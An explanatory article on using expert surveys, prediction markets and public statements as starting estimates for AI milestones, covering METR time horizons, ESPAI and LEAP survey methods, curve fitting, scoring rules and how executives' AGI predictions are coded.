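# Expert surveys and prediction markets as starting estimates for AI milestones

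## What a starting estimate for an AI milestone is

A forecast about artificial intelligence usually concerns a milestone, which is a stated capability that AI systems either reach or do not reach by a given date. Examples range from beating a professional at Go to doing every job a human can do. Because these milestones are firsts, there is no long record to forecast from, so many forecasters begin with what other people believe. Their sources are surveys of researchers, public statements and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. A starting estimate, or prior, is the probability a forecaster begins with before adding evidence or a model of their own.

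Someone in April 2026 might ask whether an AI model will, by the end of 2028, have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks. For each model, it then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human completion time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The task length at which the curve crosses 80% is the model's 80% time horizon. In April 2026 the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which presents one wave of the institute's repeated expert survey, LEAP.

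An actuary can estimate the chance that a 60-year-old dies within three years from records of thousands of other 60-year-olds. No such records exist for the eight-hour question, because a milestone is reached for the first time only once. Forecasters can use loosely similar cases, such as earlier technologies, but somebody has to choose which cases are similar.

A trend line is the nearest substitute. To get from 1.5 hours to eight, the longest horizon has to double about 2.4 times. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, put the doubling time of METR's 50% horizon at about seven months between 2019 and 2025. If the 80% horizon keeps that pace, it reaches eight hours around September 2027. The median expert in the LEAP survey answered 2030. The experts may have expected the trend to slow,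 or they may not have extrapolated it at all. The trend line alone gives a date without a probability, and that date depends on the trend continuing, which is uncertain.

### Fixing the event

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecast event has happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed early in his research that many experts made forecasts too vague for anyone to judge whether they were right. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes his remedy, which was to define the forecast by an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. For the eight-hour question, the measure is METR's published 80% horizon and the deadline is 31 December 2028.

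Some prominent AI forecasts don't define their milestones. The 2026 edition of the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its nine predictions with "AGI 2027". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the prediction comes without a definition, so there is nothing to grade it by a year later. That matters because Benaich's team does grade its old predictions. Of the previous year's ten, it counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

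The Forecasting Research Institute wrote a definition for its panel. The system must be on sale, must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. But the event the panel forecast was a majority of panelists agreeing that such a system exists, rather than the system existing.

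A written rule can still fail to settle whether a milestone has been reached. In 2025, when the longest 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, traders on the prediction market Manifold bet on how long it would be for models released by August 2026. In Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR*, they put 30% on 16 hours or more, split between two ranges (16 to 24 hours, and above). But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite then in use, so METR could hardly tell those two ranges apart. A commenter on the Manifold page shared a rough poll of METR staff about the longest horizon at the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would be above 16 hours if METR still reported a comparable figure, and only about a 60% chance that the question would have an unambiguous answer.

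The eight-hour question had the same problem within months. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that METR has added much longer tasks to the suite. A work week is far more than eight hours, but only the horizon at 80% success counts. A careful rule would also state whether a result on the new tasks can answer a question written for the old ones.

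### Dates and probabilities

"50% by the end of 2028" and "a median date of 2028" are the same claim. But a reader cannot work out the median from "30% by the end of 2028", or the reverse, without the rest of the forecast. The full forecast is a cumulative distribution, a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the milestone has been reached by then. The curve never falls, and it may stay below 100% because the milestone may never be reached.

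Here are two invented forecasts for the eight-hour question, both with a median of 2030.

| By the end of | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1% | 20% |
| 2028 | 5% | 30% |
| 2030 | 50% | 50% |
| 2032 | 95% | 58% |
| 2040 | 99% | 75% |

Someone who hears only "2030" cannot tell the narrow forecast from the wide one. The wide forecast makes arrival by 2028 six times as likely as the narrow one does, and it leaves a one-in-four chance that the milestone has still not been reached by 2040. The chance of early arrival matters to someone who has to prepare for it, while someone making a thirty-year investment cares about the chance of a late one.

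Real forecasts lose as much when people shorten them to a median. The LEAP survey's headline for AGI is 2050, but its median expert also gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Those dates are conditional, too. They assume that the panel's majority does come to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median probability for that was 80%. Multiplying through gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional curve crosses 50% in the late 2050s. (This is rough, since it treats the medians of two separate answers as if one person had given both.)

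A group's curve also combines each expert's own uncertainty with the disagreement between experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the first paper from LEAP, found that the two accounted for roughly equal shares of the variation. One of their questions was how likely AI is, by 2040, to solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less.

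### From opinions to one number

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, distinguishes model-based timelines, which come from an explicit calculation, from judgement-based ones, which come from groups or notable individuals. The starting estimates discussed here are judgement-based and have three main sources. The first is surveys, which put set questions to chosen people. Besides LEAP, the best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which goes to published AI researchers. The second is public statements that company leaders, scientists and commentators volunteer in interviews and essays. The third is prediction markets, which produce prices, and forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, which collect and score probabilities without trading.

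The sources disagree widely. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reviews expert forecasts and lists the year by which each of five groups gave AGI a 25% chance. The years run from 2026, for company leaders speaking in January 2025, to 2047, for superforecasters in 2022. Superforecasters are people chosen for their record of accurate short-range forecasts, usually on world events. The estimates differ partly because the superforecasters made theirs before ChatGPT came out, and partly because the groups had different definitions of AGI in mind.

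Getting from such material to a usable number takes six steps, which the eight-hour question can illustrate.

1. Fix the event. Different wordings can produce very different dates. In the 2023 ESPAI the median was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.
2. Collect the opinions. In the LEAP survey the superforecasters' median for the eight-hour milestone was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2037.
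3. Turn them into probabilities for the same date. The superforecasters' median means 50% by the end of 2028. The experts' median means something lower, and how much lower depends on the shape of their curve; suppose it is 30%. A remark like "we'll have this in a couple of years" contains no probability, and someone has to supply one.
4. Combine them, which forecasters call pooling or aggregation. A plain average of 50% and 30% is 40%.
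5. Correct the result for known faults. If panels like these have tended to expect benchmark results too late, the 40% should go up.
6. Update it on new evidence. On 8 May 2026, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts' median for the longest horizon by the end of the year was 3.4 hours.

The last step is easier with odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 40% is odds of 2 to 3. Suppose a forecaster starts at 40% and thinks the Mythos result is three times as likely in a world that reaches the milestone by 2028 as in one that does not. They multiply the odds by three to get 2 to 1, which is a probability of about 67%. The factor of three is a judgement, and the arithmetic does not make it more accurate.

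### Scoring a forecast

Two formulas are commonly used to grade probability forecasts once the outcome is known. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, notes that the score runs from 0 to 1 and that a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If it is written with a minus sign in front, lower is again better.

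The two invented forecasts above gave 5% and 30% for the end of 2028. Next to a plain 50%, they would score as follows.

| Forecast | Brier, if reached | Brier, if not | Log, if reached | Log, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.903 | 0.003 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.490 | 0.090 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, which is bad but finite. Their logarithmic score is infinite, so their average stays infinite however good their later forecasts are.

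Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance but reports p expects a Brier score of 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p². This is smallest at p = 0.3, where it equals 0.21. Reporting 5% instead raises it to about 0.27. Statisticians call such rules strictly proper.

One score is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, since a sensible 5% forecast will look terrible one time in twenty. Forecasts on many questions can be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 30% to each of a hundred milestones like the eight-hour one, about thirty should arrive on time.

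### Reasons for and against starting from other people

The usual reason for deferring is that the relevant knowledge is scattered. Employees of AI companies have seen the next generation of systems, academic researchers know the methods, and practised forecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. Averaging their answers draws on all of this knowledge, and their mistakes partly cancel if they are independent. Asking can also turn up things that public discussion misses. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's retrospective on the first ESPAI, from 2016, opens with the claim that the only people who predicted the AI revolution were the 352 experts who answered the survey.

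A forecaster's own model may also be wrong. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model used the brain's computing capacity to estimate when AGI would arrive, with a median of around 2050. Sarma and colleagues observe that modest changes to its estimates of biological efficiency can move the date by decades. A forecaster with a model like that has good reason to check whether informed people find its output plausible.

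Nobody has had feedback on the forecasts that matter most, because no AGI forecast has ever come true. Forecasters do get feedback on short-range questions. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast on a benchmark of hard mathematics problems was 40% and the result was 40.7%, while on a cybersecurity benchmark the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. But skill at one range may not carry over to another. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines in which the experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. It is also unclear how well the skill of automated forecasters carries over. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, they equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but it is not yet known how quickly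 their performance declines on other kinds.

Averaging also doesn't remove errors that forecasters share, however many people are surveyed. If a thousand respondents all predict a milestone three years too late for the same reason, their average will be three years too late as well. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all predicted progress that was too slow, while company leaders had predicted progress that was slightly too fast. By contrast, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task AI can handle in real research work. They could both be right if forecasters have underestimated how fast test scores would rise but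 overestimated what those scores mean in practice.

Forecasters also read the same charts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi describes many forecasters revising their timelines after a single METR report in November 2026, and complains that they should have done so months earlier. A forecaster who uses those revised opinions as a prior and then updates on the METR report counts the report twice.

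Todd, who also wrote the 80,000 Hours review, gave some weight to every group it covered but preferred to reason from the drivers of AI progress himself. He later graded the forecasts he had published in March 2025 and judged them better than most people's but still too slow.

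## How expert surveys turn opinions into dates

People have been surveying computer scientists about human-level AI for more than fifty years. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would show adult human intelligence, and had them choose from a short list of time spans. In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed 35 people at a conference in Oxford. They asked each person to name the years by which human-level machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The median year for a 50% chance was 2050.

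In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Bostrom put the same three-part question to larger groups of researchers, this time with a definition. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, their report on the survey, defines "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that matches or beats the ordinary person at the work of most professions. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. The median date they gave for an even chance of such a machine was about 2040.

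ESPAI, which began in 2016, uses the same kind of question and the same assumption about science, but it has a stricter definition of HLMI, which must do every task and do it more cheaply than people.

### One answer, from question to curve

The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain how they processed the answers.

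Suppose a respondent to the HLMI question reads the definition and the instructions to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. She then enters the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. If she gave the median answer for each probability, she would enter 5, 20 and 50, according to the raw data used in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024).

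Three points are not yet a curve. To average her answer with everyone else's, Grace and colleagues need her probability for every year, including years she never thought about. They get it by fitting a Gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves with two adjustable parameters:

F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) · θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

F(t) is the probability that HLMI has arrived within t years. The scale θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape k controls how the probability is spread between early and late years. The factor in front makes the curve level off at 100%. With k at about 1.7 and θ at about 15 years, the curve passes through two of her points (50% at 20 years and 90% at 50 years). At 5 years it gives about 9%, close to her 10%.

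She never sees this curve, and she might object to parts of it. Every Gamma curve climbs to 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view that HLMI may never happen. In this version of the question, someone with that view can only type a very large number. A few people evidently typed such numbers, because the mean answer in the 90% box was about 457,000 years.

Her curve then goes into the aggregate. For each future year, Grace and colleagues take the plain average of all the respondents' probabilities. If three people's curves stand at 10%, 45% and 95% in 2047, the average for 2047 is 50%, although none of the three named that year. The average of the 1,714 HLMI curves reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, and 2047 became the headline. (Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean gives different dates.)

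The narrow band around the average curve in the published chart shows how precisely the survey measures the average, so it shrinks as more people answer, whether or not they agree. According to Adamczewski, a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. The respondents may not know how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot".

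### Asking for a year or for a probability

Half of the respondents got the fixed-probabilities form of the question, in which they filled in a year for each given probability. The other half got the fixed-years form and filled in a probability for each given year. These are the median raw answers from 2023, as Adamczewski lists them.

| Question | Median answers |
|---|---|
| Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years |
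| Chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years | 10%, 30% and 50% |
| Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years |
| Chance of FAOL within 10, 20 and 50 years | 0%, 2% and 10% |

AI Impacts randomly assigned people to one of two questions about HLMI. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years when asked to supply years (the fixed-probabilities form), but a 30% chance within 20 years when asked to supply probabilities (the fixed-years form). People who supplied probabilities put the 10% and 50% points twice as far away as people who supplied years, at 10 years against 5 and 40 against 20. The fitted curves have the same ratio, with Grace and colleagues reporting 50% dates 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities form and 34 years away in the fixed-years form.

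The effect extends beyond HLMI to respondents' estimates of when AI could do the job of a retail salesperson. In the fixed-years form, the median chance for 2043 was 50%. In the fixed-probabilities form, a 50% date of 2043 would have been later than about 85% of respondents' answers. Earlier rounds showed the same pattern.

Nobody has shown why the two forms of the question get different answers. One guess is that the printed years work as a hint. A person with no firm view who sees "10 years, 20 years, 40 years" may take 40 years as the far end of the sensible range and spread their probabilities to match. Without those years to go by, someone asked to fill in a number of years may start from the present and not go far enough. Each participant got the same form throughout the survey, so we can't tell from the data how many would have contradicted themselves if they had answered both.

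Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight. That is reasonable without further evidence, but it means that a forecaster who adopts 2047 as a prior is adopting a compromise between the two forms' dates, roughly 2040 and 2057. The 17-year gap between the forms is larger than the 13 years by which the headline estimate moved between 2022 and 2023. That move still looks real, because even the later 2023 figure, 34 years, was shorter than the previous round's combined figure of 37 years.

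### Where the curve misses the answers

The invented respondent above was easy to fit, but many real ones are harder because a curve with two parameters can pass through any two sensible points but usually misses the third. Changing θ only stretches the curve, so it doesn't change the ratios between dates. The ratio of the 90% year to the 50% year and the ratio of the 50% year to the 10% year both depend only on k. Choosing k to match one ratio therefore fixes the other, which may not match what the respondent said.

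The fitting method determines which of the three points the curve misses. The original analysis minimised squared error, the sum over the three points of (p − q)², where p is the respondent's probability and q is the curve's. Adamczewski noticed that when the fit is poor, this method tends to match two points closely and miss the third by a wide margin. The missed point is always the 10% or the 90% one. One respondent put 90% at 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98% there. This reduced the respondent's one-in-ten chance of waiting longer than 150 years to about one in five thousand.

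He argues for log loss instead, which is −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)] summed over the points. It is the logarithmic score with the respondent's stated probability p in place of the outcome. The next table compares that bad miss with a miss of nearly the same size in the middle of the curve. The last column shows how far the log loss (with natural logarithms) exceeds its lowest possible value.

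| Respondent | Curve | Squared error | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 99.98% | 0.010 | 0.53 |

Squared error penalises the two misses equally, but log loss penalises the miss in the tail about 26 times as heavily. Minimising log loss therefore won't produce a fit that is slightly better in the middle but poor in the tail.

Adamczewski also tried curves he designed to pass exactly through all three points. He sells access to them, so he had some reason to hope they would matter. He reports that neither these curves nor fitting with log loss changed the aggregate much. He says he does not fully understand why the effect is so small, but arithmetic may partly explain it. By his rough estimate, squared error gives extremely poor fits for a bit more than 15% of the data. Raising a respondent's probability for a given year from 90% to nearly 100% changes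 it by at most ten points. If 15% of respondents all moved that far in the same direction, the average would change by 1.5 points.

So the fitting method is a poor reason to distrust the 50% date. It matters more for learning what individual experts think about very early or very late arrival, because the fitting can erase those opinions.

### Tasks and occupations

In 2023, 774 respondents got the survey's other question about human-level AI, which covers full automation of labour (FAOL), instead of the HLMI question. The survey defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL as the point when this is true of every occupation. As with HLMI, respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption.

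An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. FAOL should therefore come at most slightly later than HLMI, but the answers for the two were decades apart in every round. The 2024 figures below come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, and the numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' page for the 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

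| Round | Respondents | HLMI, 50% date | FAOL, 50% date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 | about 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Some accounts, including Portfolio's, give 2059 as the 2022 survey's estimate for HLMI. AI Impacts originally published that figure, but it became 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning.

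In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi considered what the 2023 dates would mean if taken at face value. The world would have machines that do everything better than people but would leave them largely unused for several generations, during which the machines would also be doing the AI research. He found it hard to believe that anyone expects this. No individual respondent necessarily does, because different random groups answered the two questions. But random groups of this size should not differ by 69 years on nearly the same event.

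Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they list several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues undisrupted, so FAOL respondents could allow for wars or bans. This could explain some of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if respondents were very pessimistic. When Adamczewski reran the original method on the 2023 data, FAOL reached 20% in 2051, by which time HLMI was past 50%. For disruption to explain that whole difference, respondents would have to see at least a 60% chance that it would block full automation until then.

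The order of the questions may also explain why respondents gave later dates for FAOL. Before answering that question, they dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has read only the words "every task".

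It is also possible that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" and of mental work when they read "task". The answers about the last occupations give this little support. The most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. (AI researchers may simply have a high opinion of their own work.)

Finally, respondents may have read FAOL as a question about when employers will actually replace people, even though it tells them to leave out economic deployment. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their review of AGI forecasting, where they describe the FAOL estimate as requiring deployment as well as capability. If specialists writing a review can misread the question this way, busy respondents probably can too.

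Question order and the adoption reading seem to be the more plausible explanations, but no one has tested either directly. AI Impacts could run a direct test cheaply by giving some HLMI respondents the list of occupations first.

Readers mostly see only the HLMI date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for human-level AI, and six of those gave only the HLMI date. None gave only the FAOL date. He prefers to treat the two questions as different wordings of one question, and his combined curve gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. It also uses medians where the original analysis used means. The combined forecast is harder to quote selectively, but neither group gave 2073 as its date, and if the FAOL respondents were really answering a question about adoption, including their answers makes the estimate worse.

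### Why the headline moved so far

Almost all of the questions are identical from round to round, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the dates can fairly be compared. The HLMI date moved by one year in the six years from 2016 to 2022, then by 13 years in the single year to 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The 2024 answers brought it another five years closer. AI Impacts published those answers in September 2026 but collected them in December 2024, so they predate every system released in 2025 and 2026.

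Despite the 13-year jump, the 50% dates for the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later.

Part of the explanation is the shape of the HLMI curve. In Adamczewski's rerun, it takes 16 years to rise from 20% to 50% (2031 to 2047) and another 63 to reach 80% (2110). When a curve is that flat, a small change in probability moves the date by many years. The 2023 curve rises by perhaps six to ten percentage points between 2047 and 2060, so a 13-year shift in the date is roughly equivalent to a rise in the average probability for 2060 from 50% to a little under 60%. The FAOL curve is even flatter and does not reach 80% until 2843, so the 48-year jump in its date between 2022 and 2023 may reflect an even smaller change of opinion.

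These changes are also hard to interpret because each round goes to a new set of authors, so a date can move because people have changed their minds or because different people have answered. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had taken the 2016 survey. Among the 49 who answered again, the group's 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. This 14-year shift was in the opposite direction from the later ESPAI rounds, but with so few people it was not statistically significant. Researchers whom the team first contacted in 2019 gave 2060.

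This result doesn't show whether individuals are consistent. A sample of 49 is too small to distinguish a real change of 14 years from noise when respondents disagree as widely as AI researchers do. Even if the group's date had stayed the same, individuals could have changed their answers in opposite directions. The wording effects are a reason to doubt that most respondents have a settled date in mind. Adamczewski mentions that a purist might call expert opinion on these questions undefined or unstable, instead of saying that the experts disagree.

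### LEAP, a panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute designed LEAP to track opinions over time. Murphy and colleagues describe monthly surveys that record what experts believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, and why. The experts include computer scientists, economists and people from the technology industry. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. According to Portfolio, the public forecast less progress than the experts on 71% of the questions. For example, the median expert thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public.

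The experts also disagree with each other. In early results that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises on his blog, the most optimistic quarter of the experts forecast that drugs discovered by AI will account for about 50% or more of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040. The least optimistic quarter forecast about 10% or less.

Asking several related questions can reveal tensions that a single date would hide. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts, superforecasters and the public gave median dates for METR's eight-hour milestone that were up to nine years apart. Yet they nearly agreed on how long the longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026: 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public.

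The experts' two median answers imply different rates of progress. They expected the rise from April's 1.5 hours to 3.4, about 1.2 doublings, to take a little over eight months. The rise from 3.4 to eight hours is also about 1.2 doublings, but their median of 2030 allowed up to four years for it. They may have expected a sudden slowdown, although the medians of two questions need not describe any one person's view. It seems at least as likely that people extended the trend when the question named a near date, and relied on a general sense of how long things take when it asked for a year. In ESPAI, asking for a year produced earlier forecasts, but here the later forecasts came from the question that asked for a year, so there is no simple rule for correcting the effect.

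### Questions that the panel settles itself

METR's published figures can settle the eight-hour question, but no organisation publishes a figure for whether AI progress has been "rapid" or whether AGI exists. For some questions like these, the Forecasting Research Institute asks its forecasters to predict what LEAP panellists will say at the time.

This gives a vague concept a definite outcome, but the answers are easy to misreport. One LEAP question described several scenarios for AI in 2030, including a "rapid" one, and asked what share of panellists would later choose each as the closest match to reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen. A critic in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that nobody had asked the respondents for a probability.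 The institute agreed to change the text, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The earlier version had already spread, and Wladawsky-Berger's December 2025 post still has it.

The two statements can differ widely. One expert might be sure that 2030 will look moderate to most people and rapid to 23% of the panel, and so see no chance of a majority choosing "rapid". Another might see a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that everyone chooses "rapid", and expect nobody to choose it otherwise. Both have an expected share of 23%. That share is consistent with any chance from 0% to 46% that at least half the panel chooses "rapid". The chance cannot be higher because a 46% chance of exactly half the panel choosing it already gives an expected share of 23%.

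In its 2026 question about AGI, the institute avoided this problem by asking when a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Forecasters can give that event a probability because it either happens or doesn't. The superforecasters' median year was 2047, compared with the experts' 2050, and both years are conditional on a majority agreeing before 2100.

This is still a forecast about people, because a panel could take several years to accept that a system meets the definition, or an impressive product could convince it early. The panel's membership will also have changed by 2050. ESPAI has the opposite weakness, because its HLMI question is about machines but includes no procedure for deciding when they meet its definition.

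The two groups probably disagree by more than the eight years between ESPAI's 2042 and LEAP's 2050, because their definitions imply the opposite order. HLMI covers physical work, which LEAP's definition mostly leaves out, and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while LEAP's definition lets them cost up to five times as much. A system that achieved HLMI would therefore meet nearly every part of LEAP's definition once it was on sale. LEAP's event should normally come first, apart from any delay while the system reaches the market and the panel decides. Without its condition, the LEAP median would be even later, in the late 2050s. Some of the disagreement may come from who answered and some from how the questions were worded, but the published medians aren't enough to determine how much comes from each.

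## How public statements and online commentary are used as data

ESPAI's respondents all answered a fixed question with a definition attached. When the head of an AI company says on a podcast that AGI is close, there is no such question, so anyone using the remark as a forecast has to supply the missing details. Researchers call this coding. The coder finds the original statement, decides what event it describes, turns the wording into a date or a probability, and records when the speaker said it.

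Some remarks can't be coded, even when they give a deadline, because they don't name an event that anyone could check. In December 2026, for example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed" by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

Other remarks include an event and a deadline but only a vague probability. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, as seeing a "very good chance" of AGI within five years. If the chance of arrival is the same in every year, AGI becomes 50% likely to have arrived after 3.8 years if "very good" means 60%, or after 1.5 years if it means 90%.

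### One statement, two coders

In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal published a profile of Hassabis, which the Indian newspaper Mint carried under the title *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. The profile reports that he now expects AGI within two to three years. That range is the interviewer's paraphrase. Hassabis's quoted words are "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

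One person using a statement that AGI is "two to three years" away to estimate the probability of AGI by the end of 2028 might read the phrase as a range from 2028 to 2029, take the midpoint and round down. They would then treat 2028 as the median and record a probability of 50%.

The second coder takes "within" to mean that October 2029 is a deadline. He thinks "expects" means more than an even chance, and settles on 80%. To convert this into a probability for the end of 2028, he has to assume how the chance is spread over time. If it is again the same in every year, the answer is about 69%. Neither coder has made a mistake, but the first has odds of 1 to 1 and the second has odds of more than 2 to 1.

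They could also disagree about what counts as AGI. The profile describes AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes remarks from January 2026 in which Hassabis also wanted it to match elite athletes' control of their bodies. LEAP's definition mostly leaves out physical work, so a coder who applies the January definition should expect LEAP's version of AGI to come earlier than Hassabis's date.

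The date of a statement is easily lost, though it is simple to record. The first row below comes from an interview in Kantrowitz (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, the next two come from Marcus, and the last comes from the profile.

| When Hassabis said it | His estimate for AGI | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | three to five years away | 2028–2030 |
| January 2026 | five to ten years away | 2031–2036 |
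| Late spring 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | within two to three years | 2028–2029 |

The first and last rows put Hassabis's forecast at nearly the same calendar dates. The wait shrank from 3–5 years to 2–3 years because 21 months had passed, but someone with only those two rows might report that he had become more optimistic. Between those two statements, his forecast moved later and then earlier.

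### The collection of 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to code such statements in bulk. It used 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to one year. If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down, and if the predictor gave probabilities, he took the year assigned a 50% chance. If someone had dated only a weaker or a superintelligent AI, he kept that date without correcting it. Phrases like "within thirty years" could mean a range or an end date, so he judged those from the surrounding text.

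The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts did no better than non-experts, since 34% of expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 39% of non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. It did have a column for how each person had reached their prediction, with "expert authority" as one option. That label appeared on 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, but the finding still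 circulates, including in a 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the collection. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some missing predictions, leaving 65. It then sorted the predictors by what they worked on. Among statements made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for 13 researchers working on AGI, 2051 for 16 other AI researchers and 2101 for six people outside AI and futurism. The groups seem to differ, but the samples are tiny and the gap could reflect either knowledge or temperament.

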